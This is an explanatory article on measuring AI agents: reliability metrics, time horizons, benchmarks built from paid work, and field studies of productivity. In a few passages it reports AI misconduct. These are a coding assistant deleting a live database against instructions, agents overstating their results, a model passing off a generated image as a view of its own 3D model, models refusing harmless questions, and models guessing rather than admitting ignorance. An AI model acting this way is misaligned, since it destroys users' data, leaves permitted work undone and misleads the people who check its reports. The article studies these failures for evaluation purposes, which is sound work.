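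On TaxBench, which uses questions from real tax clients, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged about 78% and was right five times out of five on about 29% of tasks. Agent B's pattern would give the same result, since $0.78^5$ is 0.289. Real tax questions surely differ in difficulty, so the close match is suspicious. Someone may have calculated the 29% from the average instead of counting it.

### Four parts of reliability

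Pass^k covers only one kind of unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and took four dimensions of reliability from those practices: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They wanted measures that would not simply rise with average success.

Their main measure of consistency uses the success rate $\hat p_t$ on each task $t$ over repeated runs:

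$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the formula measures only whether results repeat. The researchers used five runs per task, which raises the scores of erratic agents, because a few runs often give more one-sided results than the agent's true success rate. With five runs, agent B would score about 0.23 on average rather than 0.04.

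They also checked whether the agent took the same kinds of action in each run, whether it took them in the same order, and how much its costs varied. An agent that uses three tool calls on one run and 47 on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

Robustness is a ratio of success rates:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under changed conditions}}{\text{success rate under normal conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

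An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The researchers changed the conditions in three ways. They gave tool calls a 20% chance of failing, for example by timing out. They altered formats, so "14:00" might become "2:00 PM". And they had GPT-4o rephrase the instructions the way a hurried person might type them, with abbreviations and small mistakes.

For predictability, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate. Discrimination takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines the two by penalising the squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

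$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

An example adapted from the paper shows why one measure isn't enough. Both agents in the table succeed on 70% of tasks.

| | Always says 70% | Says 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which work to check. The other agent's numbers are a little off, yet a manager could accept all work it rated above 50% and never be wrong. Only the Brier score counts towards the overall score for predictability.

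Safety is one minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Rabanser and colleagues report it separately, as a condition the agent has to meet, and leave it out of the overall score, which is the average of the other three dimensions. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and wipes out a customer's records on the remaining 1% would score 0.99 for safety, which would look like a strength in an average.

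### What improved between 2024 and 2026

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests were τ-bench and GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. They ran every task five times. Where possible, they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

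| Measure | Change as newer models came out |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with no dependable improvement across both tests |
| Robustness to tool faults and new formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rephrased instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Clear improvement, especially in Claude models |
| Discrimination | Some improvement on τ-bench, none or a decline on GAIA |
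| Safety on τ-bench | Markedly fewer violations, though severe ones still occurred |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency is easier on τ-bench because it allows only a small set of actions. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a rephrased question may run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

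Most models handled tool failures well but did worse when a person reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

On predictability, the paper's text describes clear progress in calibration and some in discrimination on τ-bench, but its chart captions for that test describe all the agents as severely overconfident. According to the captions, most models' confidence scores were no better than chance at picking out correct work. Calibration on τ-bench has therefore improved from a very low level.

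The formulas may also hide some progress. An agent that fails nearly every task is very consistent, and if its confidence is equally low, it's predictable too. If it improved enough to solve about half its tasks, it could score lower on both measures. Rabanser and colleagues saw something like this on GAIA's harder questions, where some models became more consistent, probably because they kept failing. Part of the flat trend may come from comparing newer models with older ones that consistently failed. The study also predates the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models.

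The researchers list other limits. They used two tests with one scaffold each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the temperature where they perform best. The researchers argue that their measures would have exposed the weaknesses behind several public failures, including one in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. This is plausible, but they made the claim after the failures and didn't run the measures on those systems.

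### When the answer key is wrong

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Some had the wrong answer recorded as correct, and others had ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, which they compared with results on all 50.

A faulty answer key can make a good agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent solves all ten of its tasks and says each time that it is 95% sure. If the key is wrong on two of them, the agent's recorded success rate is 80%, so it seems 15 points overconfident when it was 5 points underconfident. Its outcome consistency doesn't change, because an agent marked as failing the same task on every run is still consistent.

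Accuracy was clearly higher on the clean tasks than on the full airline set, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably. Earlier results on the full set probably made agents look less able and more overconfident than they were, but bad marking is a poor explanation for their inconsistency.

### Does enough capability make an agent reliable?

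One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve anyway as agents become more capable. An agent that gets everything right is consistent by definition, and it can truthfully claim to be certain every time. Developers might therefore do better to work on capability instead.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect agent but say that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic work, and that evaluators keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Two imperfect agents with the same average can fail in very different ways, as A and B do, and the possible difference in their consistency grows with the number of repetitions. An agent that averages 99% gets five attempts in a row right at least 95% of the time, however its failures are distributed across tasks. For a hundred attempts in a row, the figure could be anywhere from 37% to 99%.

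The easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are a good test of the objection because the best models are close to perfect on them. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but the same five averaged 86% when a model had to get all four variants of a question right four times each.

Little of that loss came from repeating the same question. The top five averaged 96.9% on a single try and got 95.5% of questions right on all four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and 97.5%. On this evidence the objection is partly right, since the best model's answers to the same question hardly vary any more.

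Most of the loss came from the variants, in which the researchers had changed a name, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. This is partly because four different questions give a model four chances to get one it can't do. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon got every try right on 80.5% of the groups, compared with the 77.4% expected if its results on the four variants had been unrelated. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three. Seeing a model succeed at one version of a task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model will succeed at the next version.

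When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score for getting all 16 tries right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about pictures. Misread images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. Some failures were refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67% overall instead of 63% if it hadn't refused some harmless questions.

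Engineers define reliability more strictly than any of these tests do, as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet apply to agents in general, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or what requests an agent will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, think that the people running a particular system can settle both questions for it. They add that evidence of reliability no longer holds once someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools, so a good record from the spring may be little guide to how the same product performs in the autumn. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands the question to a person.

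### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

By that standard, many leading models do badly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

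In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its late-October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the most consistent model in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a model can be very dependable on questions within its ability and still bluff on others.

A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because it doesn't measure how much the model knows. A model that knows 67% of the answers and guesses on half of the rest answers about 17% of all questions wrong. One that knows 30% and guesses on 4% of the rest is wrong on only 3%, but it leaves 67% unanswered. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

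Comparing scores over time is also risky. The current version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* says that an October 2026 update removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed.

### From a 50% horizon to 99%

Many jobs need an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, but METR publishes time horizons only for 50% and 80% success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that even a 95% horizon couldn't be measured with confidence. Anyone who quotes a 99% horizon has therefore calculated it from a formula, and the result depends heavily on which formula they used.

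The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He compared an agent to a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of decaying in any minute however long it has already lasted. One reason to expect this of agents, as the version published by Forethought explains, is that a task may be a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. With a constant failure rate per minute of human working time, the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is a half-life:

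$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_q = T_{50}\log_2(1/q)$$

An agent's horizon $T_q$ is the task length at which it succeeds with probability $q$. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 81% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

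METR's logistic curve doesn't require a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* points out that task length can work like a chess rating, as in the formula that Arena uses for votes. Each attempt is a match between the agent and the task, and longer tasks are stronger opponents. This model fits METR's data about as well as the half-life model does, but the two give very different predictions at high success rates.

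A system might have a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. The ratio of those horizons fixes the exponent $b$ in METR's formula at about 0.59, and the 99% horizon is then $T_{50}/99^{1/b}$. The table also includes a Weibull curve, a standard way to model a failure rate that rises or falls during a task.

| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, using only the 50% point | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
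| METR's logistic curve, using both points | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull curve, using both points | 70 minutes | 7 seconds |

The 99% horizon has not been measured. Assuming a constant failure rate gives the longest estimate, but it also predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, when the system's actual figure is 70 minutes. The other two formulas fit both known points, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of almost three.

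In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. For every model, the curve implied that the failure rate fell during the task. The Weibull curves put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, although the two types of curve fit the data almost equally well. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

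Even the apparent fall in the failure rate may only reflect differences between tasks. Suppose an agent finds half of all tasks easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half hard, with a half-life of one hour. Its average success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on eight-hour tasks and 45% on 16-hour tasks. Success barely falls between eight and 16 hours, although the failure rate for each kind of task is constant, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at eight hours. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that METR's kind of curve can't rule out a constant or even rising failure rate within each task, and that only a rising rate fits if $b$ is above 1.

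Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance of succeeding twice at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than its ordinary horizon. *Within-task hazards* cites an analysis of METR's data that found this length to be only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggested.

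But this calculation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. In the same paper's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that both versions of the task shared. The test used an artificial task, so the effect may be smaller or larger in real work.

Other evidence comes from lengthening a task while keeping its type the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this for 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, a constant rate of decline fitted best. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. The paper tested only these two patterns and a straight line, so it couldn't have detected a failure rate that falls slowly.

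All these formulas describe an average over tasks, which can hide differences between tasks. Near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always solved about a third of tasks, never solved another third, and varied on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of solving each task, only about 3% of tasks would have come out the same way every time in six runs. GPT-5 was therefore more like agent A than agent B, and it may have been very reliable on some two-hour tasks even though its average on tasks of that length was close to 50%.

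A handful of runs can't prove that, however. An agent that fails 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task takes about 300 runs without a failure. Showing a 99% horizon would also take about 300 straight successes, but on different tasks of about the same length, and METR's whole January 2026 suite had only 228 tasks. The scoring would also have to be nearly flawless, because if one in a hundred tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would reach only 99%.

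## Benchmarks built from paid work

A program can score a task when there is a right answer to compare with, but most paid work has none. A client who commissions a logo, a legal memo or a market report reviews the result and either accepts it or asks for changes. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from this kind of work, and they have had to decide whose judgement should stand in for the client's.

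### A price quote, a pair of earbuds and a data breach

OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers the widest range of jobs. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, modelled on their own past work.

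Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise one of these tasks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a price quote to a prospective client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return an Excel file. An expert from the same occupation then compares the model's file with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The outputs can still contain clues to their source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

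The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers completed for paying clients through the hiring platform Upwork. The average price was about $600. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of the product's features, and supplied photographs from different angles. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find them at least as good. The share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate".

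Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train and test AI, made APEX-Agents. Its 480 tasks come from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The file system contains details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, but also papers from an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the EU. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer rather than a file. A language model marks the answer against a rubric, a list of separate facts to check.

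### Why the scores ran from 4% to 74%

In February 2026, the best score was 74% on one of these tests and 4% on another. People could cite the first score to argue that AI could nearly do office work, or the second to argue that it could do hardly any of it. Brand and Burnham compared how the three tests work.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
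| Usual output | Office documents | Written answers | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Past freelance projects |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones too | Only those needed |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI applies a rubric | Evaluators compare with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

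Differences in task length don't fully explain why models do better on some of these benchmarks than on others. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives results from July 2026, found that models succeeded about as often on Remote Labor Index projects that took freelancers a long time as on short ones. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that takes a person hours. METR's time-horizon method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, so the Center concluded that it doesn't work for this mix of jobs.

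The type of output probably matters more. Models were generally weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of such non-text work because it uses projects that evaluators could judge by eye or ear. A sample of freelance work with a lot of translation and bookkeeping might have produced a much higher automation rate.

The source of the tasks also affected the scores. Mercor used language models to help make its tasks harder for AI, so a low score on APEX-Agents partly reflects how Mercor prepared the tasks. OpenAI screened less heavily for difficulty, but it did at least a basic check that a task would take well over five minutes. The freelance projects had the advantage of being real, but freelancers received only $41 on average for handing over an old piece of work, which gave them little incentive to find a representative one.

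Some of the low scores may have been due to under-elicitation, meaning that the models could have done better with a different setup. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, they had one hour for each project and little of the right software. Photoshop doesn't run on Linux, so in one scaffold they had to use a free substitute. Another scaffold steered them towards a separate video generator that garbled text, and the errors counted against the model under test. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the makers installed more software and allowed much more time, so poor tools can't have been the main problem. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents also underrates models, because it gives them 79 tools, many of which wrap ordinary Python libraries that the models could probably use better directly.

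Finally, the percentages don't measure the same thing. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. The model therefore did better than an equal colleague would have, but it didn't necessarily do 74% of the jobs properly, because a flawed file can win if the human's was worse and a usable one can lose if the human's was excellent. The Remote Labor Index also counts ties as successes, so counting ties can't explain the gap between its results and GDPval's. APEX-Agents doesn't compare the model's work with a human's, so its 30% isn't a rate of wins and ties.

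### Higher scores later in 2026

By July 2026, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 4.2% to 15.8%, or from 10 of the 240 projects to 38.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of projects. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is only five projects and could easily be luck, but the rise to 38 projects is too large for that.

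The total rise in scores reflects both better models and better working conditions, because the older scores come from earlier setups. The three newest models worked in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that their developers sell, on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared more directly because both used the new setup, although Fable 5 costs more to run and had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50. Even so, the Center says that no client would accept any of the three Fable 5 projects it chose to display. One was a redesigned engagement ring that looked convincing until someone examined the prongs holding the stone.

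Agents' Last Exam, released in June 2026, tests AI systems on long professional tasks with verifiable results. At launch, The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported that Fable 5 scored 22.0% and that most systems failed every task in the hardest tier. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for a newer version with 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries.

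| Model | Tasks passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The first and last models in this table are four tasks apart, so their order means little. The near-doubling since June is more impressive, though some of it could be due to the new version.

The gap between the two columns is more useful to someone considering handing work to a model. If a passed task earns full marks, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged about 58% on the tasks it failed. Those tasks were often partly finished, and the value of the partial work depends on how long a person would need to work out which parts to keep.

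### Epoch AI's own office

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. Hong (2026) reported the latest results on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Two of the six led the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time.

The test grew out of an experiment by the researcher Anson Ho. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, published in February 2026, he proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, letting AI attempt them, and checking again as models improved. He began with his own job, and the AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

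Epoch expanded the experiment that autumn. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Epoch graded them on the points it would use to assess a person doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could reasonably automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on average. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

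The faults in the October round were mostly errors of judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but packed so much information into its graph that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple chart. When planning research, models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions clearly specified what to produce.

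A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of Epoch's work, because the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements. A model can also average high on a rubric and still produce a lot of unusable work, because small error rates compound over many requirements just as they do over many steps. With ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 95% of the time meets all ten only about 60% of the time, and one that meets each 65% of the time meets all ten about once in 74 attempts. A model could therefore improve steadily for a year before Epoch could hand over a single task. After that, tasks might become automatable in quick succession.

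The models at the top of the index did not meet the standard. A model can lead the index and still produce graphs that no editor would publish, because the index compares models with one another, using tests that developers and evaluators can mostly score automatically.

Impressions of the same model were much more favourable. Eight days before Hong's report, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 was "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. One of his examples was a video the model made when he asked for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. He judged it to be at about the level of a human expert.

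Mollick's and Epoch's findings are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Mollick's definition leaves out most actual jobs, and he says the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His request also let the model choose what to make, so it could avoid what it does badly, whereas an Epoch employee has to make the chart that the article needs. A superb video is good evidence of what Fable 5.2 can do at its best, but Epoch's test better addresses what an employer would want to know.

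Epoch's test has its own weaknesses. Eleven tasks from a research organisation can't represent the work of a hospital or a building firm. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. Before the October round, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Because Epoch removes the tasks that AI can do, its results will keep showing AI failing at the rest. But the removal is also reassuring, because it shows that Epoch will act on a pass as well as a failure.

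The standard may also be stricter than it sounds. Editors send back plenty of work by good employees, and "rejected or revised" covers both a draft that needs another hour's work and one that is worthless. Readers can't tell how far the models are from an employee without knowing how often an employee's first draft meets every point on the rubric.

### Research papers and a new training method

Two other studies in 2026 tested whether AI could do original AI research, and both compared its work with research people had already finished. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents got computing credits, a virtual machine and web access, and did all the engineering themselves. Those researchers then reviewed the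 agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers. R&D World reports that the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, where 1 means a strong reject. The reviewers criticised weak experiments, unsupported conclusions, a shallow grasp of earlier research and almost unreadable prose. One reviewer, David Africa, called the choice of experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had made some of its choices after seeing the results.

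NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so a rejection alone would be weak evidence, but these scores are near the bottom of the scale. The reviewers knew where the difficulties lay, which made them hard to impress with good presentation. They may also have been harsh on approaches that differed from their own, and Africa was both a reviewer and a co-author of the study. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at this kind of work, but the study gives a detailed example of agents managing the engineering and failing at the research.

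That split affects how much AI could speed up a whole project. The researchers' own article, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If engineering takes up 60% of a project and AI does it 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster, because choosing the question, designing the experiment and interpreting the results still take as long as before.

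*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports Epoch's October test, which used a measurement instead of reviewers' opinions. Two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, trying to invent a way of training AI that was as good as a recent human method they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the human method and so weren't really inventing anything. Because a measured gain can't depend on a reviewer's taste, the result strengthens the case that AI could not fully automate research at that time. However, the test covers only one problem, and a hard one, since most attempts by people don't match a method that researchers considered worth publishing.

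### The agent's account of its own work

The models in Owen's test wrote reports that overstated what they had achieved. Epoch AI subtitled its summary of the test "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

At the end of a long job, an agent usually writes a message about what it did, and a busy manager will read the message before opening the files. The message is fluent, nobody has scored it, and it describes work the manager hasn't checked, so it can mislead the manager in the same ways a chat can. An added problem is that nobody watched the agent during the hours it worked. Even if the task has a strict standard, a manager who relies on the agent's summary to decide whether the work meets it is judging by impression.

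This can happen without an agent lying. If GPT-6 Astra didn't recognise that its own text limit had caused the missing answers, it could have accurately reported what it had concluded. A reader would have had to check the settings to discover that the finding was a mistake in the setup. Another case from the Remote Labor Index is harder to excuse. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then delivered an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a view of that model.

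The Center for AI Safety found that agents were generally too optimistic about their own output and rarely criticised it. A second agent, the critic, improved the results by opening the files and comparing them with the client's brief. This suggests that checking the work helps more than asking the agent whether it is finished.

An AI checker has limits too. The Center built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until the judge's overall pass rate for four older models matched the evaluators' rate. The Center then tried the judge on two new models.

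| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed two to three times as many of the new models' projects as people did. To detect the problem with the bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at its shape, and current agents are still poor at operating such programs. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to show that one version of an agent is better than another, but it can't yet certify that the work is acceptable. A developer who trained agents to satisfy it might get better pictures without the work they are supposed to show.

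A few small checks on the files help a manager more than a careful reading of the summary. In Epoch's experiment, counting the runs with no answer would have revealed the problem. For the monthly sales report, the manager could add up one region's figures by hand.

### Polish, missing context and the choice of jobs

Appearance can also sway human experts. In the first round of GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 largely because of its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 followed instructions better. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a general prompt that told it to check its work, look at its pages as images and write less. The stray black squares that had been in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

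Some of that gain was deserved, since a client would object to black squares and the prompt also asked for correct content. Graders also took far longer over each comparison than a typical voter on a public leaderboard. But two experts still agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict on a single file is weak evidence. OpenAI reduced this problem by collecting nine comparisons for each task and model. As with public votes, extra comparisons don't correct a bias that the graders share, and Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI has said little about how it gets experts to judge as a paying customer would.

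The more serious limitation is that someone has already done much of the job before the model starts, by finding the right files, settling what the client wants and writing it down. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context. On all three tests from Brand and Burnham's comparison, the model gets one set of instructions and returns one set of files, with no chance to ask what the client meant or show a rough draft. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer with a good brief, but much less so for an employee who is told "the same as last month, but shorter" and knows which colleague to ask. The irrelevant files in APEX-Agents recreate some of the mess of an office, but the model still has no colleagues to ask.

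A benchmark can become easier over time even if its tasks stay the same. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but a model attempting it now can look up what happened.

The choice of jobs affects a benchmark's results. GDPval leaves out manual work, as well as computer work that depends on talking to other people, using a company's private software or knowing things nobody has written down. Those parts may take up most of the working day even in the 44 occupations it covers. A high score is therefore evidence of how well AI can produce the documents that accountants or nurses produce, but weak evidence of whether it could do their jobs.

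In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to the sample for a different reason. They argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam are wrong to choose fields by their share of GDP or from official lists of occupations, because AI's effects are so uneven. For many tasks, they say, the most expensive models already cost more than they are worth. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This sample suits an investor who wants to know what the next model will be worth. A labour ministry would learn more from GDPval, because most of the people it is responsible for don't work in fields like chip design.

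## Measuring AI in people's actual work

In the benchmarks built from paid work, the model gets its instructions and works alone. In most offices, an employee decides what to give the model, rewrites the request, and checks and repairs the answer, which all takes time. Field studies measure the person and the AI together, usually by comparing work done with AI to work done without it. Some also ask people how much they think AI helped, so researchers can compare those impressions with the time the work actually took.

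### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The best-known of these studies is a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

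Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were defined before the toss, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one job into three. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, reported their own hours and earned $150 an hour.

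The table converts the results into minutes, for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

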